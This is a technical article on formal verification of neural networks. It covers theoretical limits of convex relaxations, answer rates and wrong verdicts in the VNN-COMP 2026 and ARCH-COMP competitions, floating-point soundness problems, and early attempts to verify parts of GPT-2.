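The triangle relaxation treats x₁ − x₂ as a single number and ignores the two separate inputs. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) also relax one neuron at a time, but over all its inputs. For the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂), their formula gives two upper limits on the output, x₁ and 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ to the second gives exactly 1. The next step therefore starts from an exact bound, and the result stays at 1 however many inputs follow.

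A neuron with 20 inputs can need up to 1,847,560 such limits. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use an algorithm that finds a violated limit, if there is one, in time proportional to the number of inputs, so the solver can add only the limits it needs instead of listing them all. In their experiments, even a fast version of the method did better than the optimal triangle relaxation.

The new relaxation overcomes the barrier as Salman and colleagues defined it, but the bound for g stays at 0.5. The two neurons in g, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), have one input each, and for a single input the new relaxation is the same as the triangle relaxation. The error comes from treating the two neurons separately.

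### Relaxing whole layers

A multi-neuron relaxation handles several neurons together. As x runs from −1 to 1, the triple (x, ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) traces two straight segments. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x is zero on both segments, so it is also zero on their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them. A relaxation that uses this set proves the property of g without splitting.

One might hope that joining enough neurons would always remove the error. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that it does not. They considered the tightest relaxation that works layer by layer, which uses the convex hull of everything a whole layer can do, and constructed networks on which it fails. One of them has a single input x between −1 and 1:

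1. The first layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x). As x increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), turns a corner and continues to (2, 1).
2. Any convex set that contains this path also contains the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The midpoint of that line is (1, 0.5), which no input produces.
3. The rest of the network computes 2T(|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 0.5|) for some positive number T. On the true path this is never below T, but at (1, 0.5) it is 0.
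4. The verifier has to allow for (1, 0.5), so its lower bound is at most 0 and the error is at least T.

Constraints on later layers can't remove the false point. Each set of constraints links only neighbouring layers and, to stay sound, must allow every value that the earlier constraints allow.

Since T can be any positive number, the error has no upper limit. Mao and colleagues also proved that the ratio of the computed range to the true range can be arbitrarily large, so the error is not just a result of a large T making the true outputs large.

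A relaxation can also cover several consecutive layers at once. Covering all of them makes it exact, but computing it is then no easier than the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues showed that a relaxation covering any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them, even 99 percent, fails on some networks. They proved this by separating the two parts of the example with layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, adding enough that no group of jointly relaxed layers reaches from one part to the other. They checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and extended the results to sigmoid and tanh networks.

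### Two ways to regain completeness

Splitting restores exact bounds. If the verifier splits the example at x = 0, each half of the path is a straight segment, which is already convex, so the false point disappears and the lower bound is exactly T. Mao and colleagues proved that the whole-layer relaxation is exact whenever every piece of the region stays convex through all the layers.

Tighter relaxations can also reduce the number of cases a verifier must check. Branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation needs 2^(d−1) cases to find the exact maximum of d inputs, or about a million for 21 inputs, while the whole-layer relaxation needs only one. The advantage may be smaller on trained networks, and the whole-layer relaxation takes more computation to bound each case.

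Another way is to add neurons that leave the network's outputs unchanged. If m and n are the true minimum and maximum of an output y, the extra layers compute

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This always equals y, because y always lies between m and n. The whole-layer relaxation can bound the result between m and n, no matter how loose its earlier bounds were. The construction is useless in practice, because anyone who knew m and n would not need a verifier. But it proves that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by at least one network that the whole-layer relaxation bounds exactly.

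### Functions that no choice of weights makes easy

Many different networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. The table combines its results with those of Mao and colleagues. All the functions are continuous and piecewise linear, and "no" means that at least one function of that kind has no network that the relaxation bounds exactly.

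| Relaxation | One input, never decreasing | One input, convex | One input, any shape | max(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open in 2023 | no |
| Whole layer | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last column is surprising because the maximum is a simple function. It never decreases when an input rises, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range there. Yet Baader and colleagues proved that the triangle relaxation doesn't give exact bounds for any finite ReLU network that computes the maximum.

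Interval arithmetic has a more basic limit. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labeled negative and 0 labeled positive. A perfectly robust classifier is positive everywhere between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, and a small ReLU network can do this. Its output is continuous, so it must be 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues proved that whenever a network has the same output at two points, some slightly smaller interval between them has interval bounds that include this output. Here those bounds include 0, so the verifier can't prove that any such ReLU network, whatever its size, is positive throughout the smaller interval.

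The theorem requires proofs at every radius below 1, the radius at which neighbouring regions touch and the margin falls to zero. An earlier result, which Baader and colleagues cite, shows that for any continuous function, some network approximates it with interval bounds as close to exact as desired. If the required radius were only 0.9, a suitable network would therefore exist, though it might be very large. Networks with one hidden layer are limited even when there are gaps between the regions: if the points are 2 apart and their labels alternate, no such network allows interval proofs at radius 0.5 for nine or more points.

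### What precision costs

The fastest bounds to compute need one pass through the network that uses each weight a fixed number of times, so the amount of computation is proportional to the number of weights. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) gives the computation for K passes over M weights as O(KM), meaning at most a constant times K times M. Methods that carry linear bounds from layer to layer first need bounds for every earlier layer, and Salman and colleagues note that the computation for these methods grows with the square of the depth.

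Semidefinite relaxations are often tighter because they also constrain the products of pairs of neuron values, but 10,000 neurons have about 100 million such products. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, describe these methods as too computationally demanding above that size, while bound propagation handles networks with millions of neurons. Exact case analysis takes even more computation, since each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases.

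Verification can even be written exactly as a convex problem, a type that is usually easy to solve. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) explains that this doesn't help because just checking whether a candidate satisfies the constraints is NP-hard. The convex form moves the difficulty from the number of cases into the constraints. Zhang and colleagues relax these constraints slightly, and in a test on 100 networks their bounds matched the exact answer in 95 percent of instances.

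The relaxation should also suit the shape of the region. Chiu and colleagues studied balls, which are regions that limit the total (Euclidean) size of a change. The corners of a box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for a small colour image. By following the ball's shape more closely, they increased the share of verified images by 17 to 57.5 percentage points on five networks, without splitting. So an "unknown" from one fast verifier is only weak evidence about what another would return.

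### Training networks for verification

At each step, certified training computes an upper bound on the network's worst error in a region around each example, then adjusts the weights to lower that bound. Real weaknesses in the network and looseness in the calculation both raise the bound, so training favours weights that a verifier can bound tightly.

For a neuron whose input runs from l to u, the triangle relaxation's largest error is −lu/(u − l). This is 0.5 for the range −1 to 1 and 0.25 for the narrower range −0.5 to 0.5. Shifting the range −1 to 1 without changing its width also reduces the error. At −0.1 to 1.9 the error is 0.095, and at 0 to 2 the neuron is stable and the error is zero. Training can therefore tighten bounds by narrowing the ranges or by moving them away from zero. When fewer neurons are unstable, a complete verifier also has fewer cases to check.

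Salman and colleagues found a large effect when they compared two networks with the same architecture and ε. One was trained for verifiability and the other on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. The optimal triangle relaxation left about 3 percent of images undecided on the first network and 45 percent on the second. The exact solver, given an hour per image, settled every image on the first network but left 18 percent open on the second. The faster exact runs suggest that training for verifiability reduced the number of unstable neurons, but tighter bounds could also explain them.

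Interval arithmetic, the loosest of these relaxations, has worked best for certified training. Baader and colleagues report that all the leading methods of 2023 relied on it, because tighter relaxations make the optimisation much harder. Networks trained with interval arithmetic are easier to verify but less accurate.

Training can't remove the theoretical limits for the maximum function and the three points, because those limits hold for every choice of weights. It can still make the error smaller than the margin on many queries, which is enough for a proof. But the training objective covers only certain regions and one property, so bounds may still be loose for a larger ε or a different property. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations, which can exactly bound at least one network for every piecewise linear function, but they leave practical algorithms to future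 work.

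## How often verifiers fail to answer

The best verifier in VNN-COMP 2026 left about 6 percent of the queries unanswered, and seven of the thirteen entrants left at least 47 percent unanswered. Engineers can't use these figures to predict the rate on a new network, because the people who proposed the queries often deliberately picked hard ones. A study of whole test sets found timeout rates between 1 and 14 percent on networks trained to be easy to verify.

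### Rules and time limits

The competition groups its queries into benchmarks, and the team that proposes a benchmark sets its time limits. Ladner and colleagues report results for 3,373 queries from the 24 benchmarks of the main ("regular") track. The time limit is 20 seconds for a query about a sentence classifier, 116 seconds for one about ACAS Xu, and an average of 20 minutes for one about the image classifier VGG-16. The average across the track is 141 seconds.

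Each team chose one of three machines that cost the same to rent from Amazon. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 gigabytes of memory and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of its own. The other three used a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card.

A correct verdict scores 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an unknown scores nothing. Guessing "proved" would raise a team's score only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses were right, so teams have a strong reason to let their tools return "unknown" rather than guess. The teams also supply their tools' settings, and several tune them for individual benchmarks, so someone who runs the same tool with default settings may get fewer answers.

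### Results by tool and benchmark

The winner was α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It computes its bounds on a graphics card. It returned a correct verdict within the time limit on 3,164 queries, of which 1,982 were "proved" and 1,182 "violated". Of the remaining 209 queries, one received a wrong verdict and 208, or 6.2 percent of the track's queries, received no answer. On the smaller extended track, α,β-CROWN got credit for all 245 queries.

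Five image-classification benchmarks account for 190 of α,β-CROWN's 208 unknowns, and the tool settled every query on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. The overall percentage of unanswered queries depends on which benchmarks are included. Almost a third of the track's queries, 1,080 in all, are about sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Without that benchmark, it would have left 9.1 percent of queries unanswered.

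The table shows the share of queries that each of four tools settled in six benchmarks. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, respectively. The YOLO benchmark uses a reduced version of the YOLO object detector. The property to verify is that at least one bounding box still locates the right object after a small change to the image. PyRAT comes from the French research institute CEA-List. A dash means the results list no verdicts from that tool.

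| Benchmark | Queries | Average time limit | α,β-CROWN (1st) | PyRAT (3rd) | NNV (5th) | SuperSimple (9th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 100% | 100% | 95.2% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 80.0% | 59.5% | 52.5% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100 s | 88.5% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 17.5% |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 100 s | 61.5% | 35.0% | – | – |
| YOLO | 72 | 300 s | 91.7% | 69.4% | – | 11.1% |
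| VGG-16 | 18 | 1,200 s | 100% | 83.3% | – | – |

The choice of tool makes a large difference. On TinyImageNet, with the same time limit and type of machine, PyRAT left 45 percent of the queries unanswered and α,β-CROWN left 11.5 percent.

SuperSimple, which only runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting, is a useful baseline. Over the whole track, it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27 percent as many. The extra techniques in the best tools mostly help prove properties that are true.

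Finding counterexamples can also be the hard part. The traffic-sign benchmark uses networks whose neurons output only +1 or −1. Attacks have little to guide them on these networks, because a small change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, the second-placed tool for 22 and PyRAT for one. No tool proved any of the remaining nine.

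Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, settled 3,108 queries. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. A new team can now get close to the best answer rate without years of development.

### Why VGG-16 was easier than a tiny transformer

α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but left open 77 of 200 queries about the two vision transformers, which have at most 76,000 weights each. These figures exclude a disputed result from another tool, ACT, which reported all 200 transformer queries as proved. The number of weights mostly determines how long one round of bounding takes. The number of rounds a proof needs depends on the kind of operations in the network, the size of the input region and the margin of the property.

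The operations in a transformer are harder to bound. VGG-16 multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and then applies ReLU and max pooling, which picks the largest of several values. All of these are piecewise linear, so after enough splits the bounds become exact. A transformer contains attention layers, which compare the parts of an input with one another. For an image, the parts are square patches. An attention layer

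1. computes two lists of numbers for each patch and multiplies one patch's first list with another patch's second list to get a score for the pair;
2. turns the scores into proportions with the softmax function, which uses exponentials and a division;
3. multiplies the proportions by a third list of numbers from each patch.

Steps 1 and 3 multiply quantities that both depend on the input. If a and b are each between −1 and 1, their product is 1 when both are 1 and when both are −1. Any convex relaxation that contains these two points also contains their midpoint, where a and b are 0 but the product is given as 1. The true product there is 0, so the relaxation is off by 1.

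Splitting an unstable ReLU at zero removes its error completely. For a product, halving both ranges gives four cases, each with a largest error 1/4 of the original. Another round gives 16 cases and reduces the largest error to 1/16 of the original. The error never reaches zero, so the verifier has to keep splitting until the error is smaller than the margin. An attention layer has many such products, and their errors add up.

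The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, had already made the networks easier to verify. The networks have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they split a 32-by-32 image into only 4 or 16 patches. The team also replaced standard layer normalization, which divides by a quantity computed from the input, with a version that uses fixed numbers. The networks classify only about 60 percent of test images correctly.

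The input regions also differ. In some VGG-16 queries only a single pixel can change, while in others all 150,528 pixel values can. When few pixel values can change, most neurons probably stay on one side of zero, even in a large network. In every transformer query, all 3,072 pixel values can change by up to 1/255.

Another benchmark supports this explanation. Its networks have up to 68 million weights and contain image generators, some of them built with vision transformers. The networks take only five inputs, each confined to a small range, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 queries. So a verifier can sometimes handle even a fairly large transformer if the input region is small and has few dimensions.

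The VGG-16 result also comes from a small sample of 18 queries, run with a generous time limit. A verifier that failed on 5 percent of such queries would still answer all 18 in a random sample about 40 percent of the time. The VGG-16 queries use randomly chosen images and pixels, whereas the team removed the easy queries from the transformer set.

### How filtering changes the rate

For the transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team first ran an attack with 1,000 random restarts on each test image and dropped the images where it found a counterexample. They also dropped the images that a fast method without splitting could easily verify. The 200 queries are a random sample of the rest.

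Calculating the rate for ordinary test images requires knowing how many the filter removed. The tool left 38.5 percent of the sample unresolved. This competition result is compatible with a rate over all test images of about 19 percent if the filter kept half of them, or about 4 percent if it kept one in ten.

The same team filtered CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet in a similar way. They removed the queries that CROWN, a fast bounding method, could prove, but kept a small proportion with known counterexamples, around 18 percent on CIFAR-100. As a result, SuperSimple, whose proofs rely on CROWN and an optimised version of it, proved nothing on either benchmark, though it found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100 and 35 on TinyImageNet. It would have done much better on an unfiltered set of images with the same networks.

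ReLUSplitter, another 2026 benchmark, makes queries harder without changing the correct verdict. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University took queries from earlier competitions and rewrote the networks to make stable neurons unstable while keeping the output the same for every input. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 queries, PyRAT 78 percent and NNV 48 percent. An answer rate therefore depends partly on how the network is written, and two teams that deploy the same function could get different verdicts from the same tool.

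The way benchmarks are chosen may also make the competition look easier than practice. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, which favours networks that many tools can process. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, and developers are likely to propose problems that suit their own verifier. However, one of the seven is the transformer benchmark, where α,β-CROWN left the most queries open.

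### The rate on whole test sets

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the competition's organisers, measured the rate without a filter, and Ladner and colleagues include the results in their description of a new benchmark. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method of certified training and ran α,β-CROWN with its standard settings on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (4.99 percent) timed out. The timeouts alone took almost 35 days of computing time.

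| Images | ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

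How often verifiers fail to answer varies by a factor of eleven among networks of similar design. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the wider network is about two percentage points more accurate but has more than twice as many timeouts. With ε = 8/255, width makes no difference and timeouts are rare. Kaulen trained each network for its own ε, and training for a large ε probably pushes more neurons into a stable state, which would explain why timeouts are rare despite the larger region. This training also lowers accuracy to about 57 percent.

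The 5 percent average includes queries that need no proof. The networks misclassify about 23,300 of the 60,000 images, and those count as failures in certified accuracy whether or not the verifier answers. If all the timeouts fell on the other 36,700 images, the timeout rate among correctly classified images was 8.2 percent on average and 16.8 percent for the worst network. These rates are more relevant to someone who wants guarantees for the images that the network classifies correctly.

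Kaulen then drew the competition benchmark from the same queries. For each network, the sample has two queries that had taken less than 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. Known timeouts therefore made up 30 percent of the sample, compared with 5 percent of the full set. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes, α,β-CROWN left 22 of these 60 queries (37 percent) unanswered. Both tests used the same tool and networks. The difference comes mostly from how the queries were selected, and less from the shorter time limit.

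The 5 percent figure is probably too low for networks not trained with verification in mind. In 2019, Salman and colleagues gave an exact solver an hour per image on an ordinary digit classifier with only 200 hidden neurons, and it ran out of time on about 28 percent of the images. Solvers have improved a great deal since, but nobody seems to have repeated Kaulen's measurement on ordinary networks of a practical size.

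### Comparison with earlier years

The competition's overall answer rate is a poor measure of progress because the set of queries keeps changing. The 2024 edition had 12 regular benchmarks (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*), the 2025 edition had 16 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 edition had 24. The scoring rules and the three types of machine stayed the same, and α,β-CROWN won each time.

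Even an unchanged query may not be strictly comparable between 2025 and 2026. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the query's constraints by a small tolerance, so a true property could be judged violated, and two tools with opposite verdicts could both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers' ideas for future editions include benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year.

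NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, allows a rough comparison between the two years because its listed code version is the same in both. It came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, when PyRAT and the newcomer Vibecheck finished ahead of it. Better competitors explain only part of the drop, because the benchmarks also changed.

Verifiers have clearly improved on ACAS Xu since 2017. That year, Reluplex took hours on some of the ten rules and timed out on another. The 2026 benchmark uses the same rules and checks the first four on all 45 networks. Three tools settled all 186 queries in at most 116 seconds per query, and PyRAT proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds. A query on a small ReLU network that returned "unknown" in 2017 would probably get an answer today, although faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

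### Networks in a control loop

VNN-COMP checks what a network outputs when it runs once. A network that steers a vehicle runs many times, and each output affects its next input. ARCH-COMP, another annual event, compares tools on such closed-loop systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools on 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, aircraft collision avoidance and spacecraft docking.

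To verify a control loop, a tool

1. starts with the set of all possible initial states, such as a range of distances and speeds;
2. bounds the network's outputs over that set;
3. uses the equations of motion to bound the states that the system can reach by the next control step;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new set until the end of the period.

Any looseness in one round makes the starting set of the next round too large, so the error can grow quickly. The cruise controller acts every 0.1 seconds for 5 seconds, or 50 rounds. In the cart-pole benchmark, a network balances a pole on a moving cart and acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 rounds.

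The 12 benchmarks contain 23 queries. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, proved 13 of them in full and found violations in seven. CROWN-Reach, which extends the α,β-CROWN approach to control loops, proved 14 and also found violations in seven. Together, the tools settled every query except two, one for the cart-pole and one for spacecraft docking.

The properties in the unsettled queries appear to hold in simulation. In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. The simulated runs are stable, but the set of states that CORA computes grows too large to be useful. JuliaReach, the third tool, could prove the property after the range of initial velocities was halved in both directions, which leaves a quarter of the original region. For the cart-pole, CORA succeeded after all four ranges were shrunk to 40 percent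 of their width, which leaves about 2.6 percent of the region's volume.

On the quadrotor benchmark, JuliaReach returned "unknown" on the full query and could prove only a version in which each of the six initial ranges was a hundred times narrower. CORA proved the full query in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also proved it, but had to split the region into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes.

Training has a large effect here too. The navigation benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and one trained on sets of states instead of single states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained controller. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

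The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, whereas the benchmarks specify that it acts at fixed intervals and holds its output in between. For a single pendulum, immrax found a violation where the other three tools proved the property. Both results can be right because they apply to different models of the control loop.

ARCH-COMP used the same benchmarks and hardware as in 2025, so its results can be compared directly between the two years, unlike VNN-COMP's. Sasaki and colleagues report that the sets of proved, violated and unknown queries barely changed. Some answers came faster, with JuliaReach cutting one proof from 40 minutes to 14 and another from 232 seconds to 66. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so the remaining difficulty comes mainly from the control loop and the properties rather than network size.

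### How far verifiers are from language models

About a third of the regular VNN-COMP queries concern language, but none of them includes a language model. The safeNLP benchmark checks two small classifiers that could screen messages for a chatbot. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence. The proposers generated variants of a sentence with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contains the variants' number lists. The verifier must show that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

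α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. A proof says nothing about a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box. A counterexample is also hard to interpret, because it is a point in the box and may not correspond to any real sentence.

Few general-purpose verifiers handle transformers well. *NNV3* (2026), which describes a new version of the Vanderbilt tool, lists eight supported network types, including graph and video networks, but not transformers. The new version also has a sampling mode for larger networks, which gives probabilistic guarantees instead of proofs.

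Researchers verify parts of real language models. A common test case is GPT-2, released in 2019. Its smallest version has 124 million weights in 12 layers, which makes it much smaller than current models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether a finding about attention in the model's first two layers on one input also holds for all nearby inputs.

GPT-2 represents each word or part of a word with 768 numbers, and each attention score comes from multiplying two such lists. Even for one attention layer, a full description of the possible scores would need 768 × 768, or about 590,000, terms for each score. The method instead computes bounds directly from the formula for the score, which takes about one second per sample. The test covered 480 combinations of five samples, 12 attention heads and eight positions in the text.

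Results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. CROWN gave better results than interval arithmetic on small models but worse on GPT-2. A team that chooses a verifier by testing it on small networks could therefore pick the wrong one.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, check a different property, layer by layer. To understand a language model, researchers often train a simpler network to imitate one of its layers and then read the simpler network's features, such as one that responds to text about pathogens. This is only safe if the imitation stays close to the original on all relevant inputs. Ladner and Althoff therefore check whether corresponding numbers in the two outputs differ by at most δ for every input in a region that represents paraphrases of a sentence.

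A binary search finds the smallest δ that the verifier can prove. An attack looks for inputs with a large difference, but the largest difference it finds is only a lower limit, because it may miss worse inputs. The query is unanswered for any δ between these two values. Ladner and Althoff found that both values rise in the later layers of GPT-2, so the imitations do get worse there, and loose bounds are not the only cause of the higher provable δ. Retraining one imitation with verification in mind lowered the provable δ by about 90 percent.

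To build the region for each query, Ladner and Althoff run the model on particular paraphrases, collect the values that reach each layer, and take the convex hull of those values. A guarantee for the whole model would require carrying the set of paraphrases through every layer, and they state that verifiers do not yet scale to this. A paraphrase that they did not run could produce values outside the hull, and the proof would not apply to it.

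Better verifiers would not turn all of these unknowns into proofs. In the same experiments, replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21 percent of cases. For those sentences, it is false that synonyms leave the prediction unchanged, so a complete verifier would return "violated".

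## Verdicts that are definite but wrong

In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one incorrect result. A deployment rule that treats every "proved" verdict as certain could therefore allow the use of a network that violates the property it was checked for. Some wrong verdicts come from rounding, which many verifiers model inaccurately, and others come from ordinary bugs.

### Proofs about real numbers

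Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits. The number 2^53 + 1 needs 54, so the computer rounds it to 2^53. An example from *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that the order of operations can therefore change the result. Worked from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

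Rounding can make a property fail on a computer even though a verifier has correctly proved it over the real numbers. Suppose a network computes (x + 2^53) − 2^53, and the property is that the output exceeds 0.5 for every x between 0.6 and 1. Over the real numbers the output equals x, so the property holds and a sound verifier can prove it. On a computer, x + 2^53 rounds to 2^53, so the output is 0 for every x in that range.

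Ordinary components have the same problem on a smaller scale. Manino and colleagues give the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x rises over the real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but a slightly larger input of about 15.0000029 gives about 0.9374999. The gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers doubles at 16, so the computer has to round 1 + x. Here it rounds up, which makes the fraction too small.

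A small rounding error matters only if the margin is also tiny or later layers amplify the error. An attacker can search for these cases. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed an efficient search for inputs that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims about a trained network. They also constructed networks on which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. Their work and that of Zombori and colleagues were the first to show that rounding can make a verifier's claims false.

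Rounding seems to change few verdicts when no attacker is exploiting it. Manino and colleagues translated several VNN-COMP networks into C code and replayed the known counterexamples for 208 violated queries. For all but two, at least one counterexample still worked. This test doesn't show how many proofs would still hold after translation, because a proof has no single input to replay.

Developers can protect a verifier against rounding errors by having it round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and add an allowance for rounding inside the network. These slightly wider bounds may turn a few proofs into unknowns. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they don't extend this claim to graphics cards, which PyRAT can also use.

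### One network on two machines

Because the order of additions affects the result, two machines can run the same network on the same input and get different outputs. ONNX, the file format for networks in VNN-COMP, doesn't specify the order of operations, so the file a verifier checks doesn't fully determine what the deployed network will compute.

The competition's organisers first noticed this problem in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues report that some inputs violated the property on the machine where a tool found them, but not on the machine that checked the results. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once with exact checks and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the participants that the choice of scoring only swapped fifth and sixth place.

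The tolerance had a much larger effect, raising the number of errors from 62 to 495. All 433 additional errors were "proved" verdicts that had counted as correct under exact checks. SobolBox, whose proofs are unsound by design, produced 382 of them. The others came from NNV (19), CORA (18), NeuralSAT (12) and PyRAT (2). These proofs may still be correct, since a true property can have a margin below a millionth. But a proof with such a small margin gives little assurance about the same network on different hardware.

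Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. The input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample overrules any tool that returned "proved". If the output falls short of breaking the property by up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but other tools lose nothing. Two tools with opposite verdicts on a borderline query can therefore both earn points. The organisers call the rule a compromise because the result of a borderline check still depends on the software that runs the network.

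Before deploying a network, a team can avoid most of these wrong verdicts by proving a slightly stricter property, with a margin larger than the possible rounding error.

### Incorrect results in 2026

The table lists every tool with an incorrect result in the regular track. The last column gives incorrect results as a share of correct and incorrect results together.

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | Share incorrect |
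|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |

The organisers' error counts combine false proofs with "violated" verdicts that lack a valid counterexample. Only a false proof would lead someone to approve a network wrongly. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the tool's counterexamples, so most of its 955 errors probably concern properties that really are violated. The sentence-classifier benchmark accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 errors and 54 of nnenum's 58, which suggests one or two specific bugs in each tool.

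The table also omits any undetected false proofs. The organisers don't know the right answer to most queries, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample.

### The disputed transformer proofs

ACT, from the University of New South Wales, returned "proved" on all 200 vision-transformer queries, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, did so on 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200, so ACT received full points. The α,β-CROWN team, which built the benchmark, warns that it may not expose unsound verifiers because the team had filtered out most queries with counterexamples.

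ACT's other results give reason for doubt. On CIFAR-100 it proved 35 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, it gave seven incorrect results, while six other tools settled all 72 queries correctly. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a precedent from 2023. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported 100 percent on a vision-transformer benchmark from the same team, but the result was unsound because of a problem with an external solver. None of this proves that ACT is wrong about the 77 extra queries, but a deployment decision shouldn't rest on them.

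### When a guess pays

With 10 points for a correct verdict, −150 for a wrong one and 0 for an unknown, a tool should answer only when it is confident enough. If p is the probability that a definite verdict is right, the expected score for answering is

10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150.

This is above zero only if p exceeds 150/160, or 93.75 percent.

This calculation assumes that the organisers catch every error. A false proof that nobody refutes earns 10 points, just like a correct one. If they catch a false proof with probability d, the expected score for answering "proved" is

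10 − 160d(1 − p).

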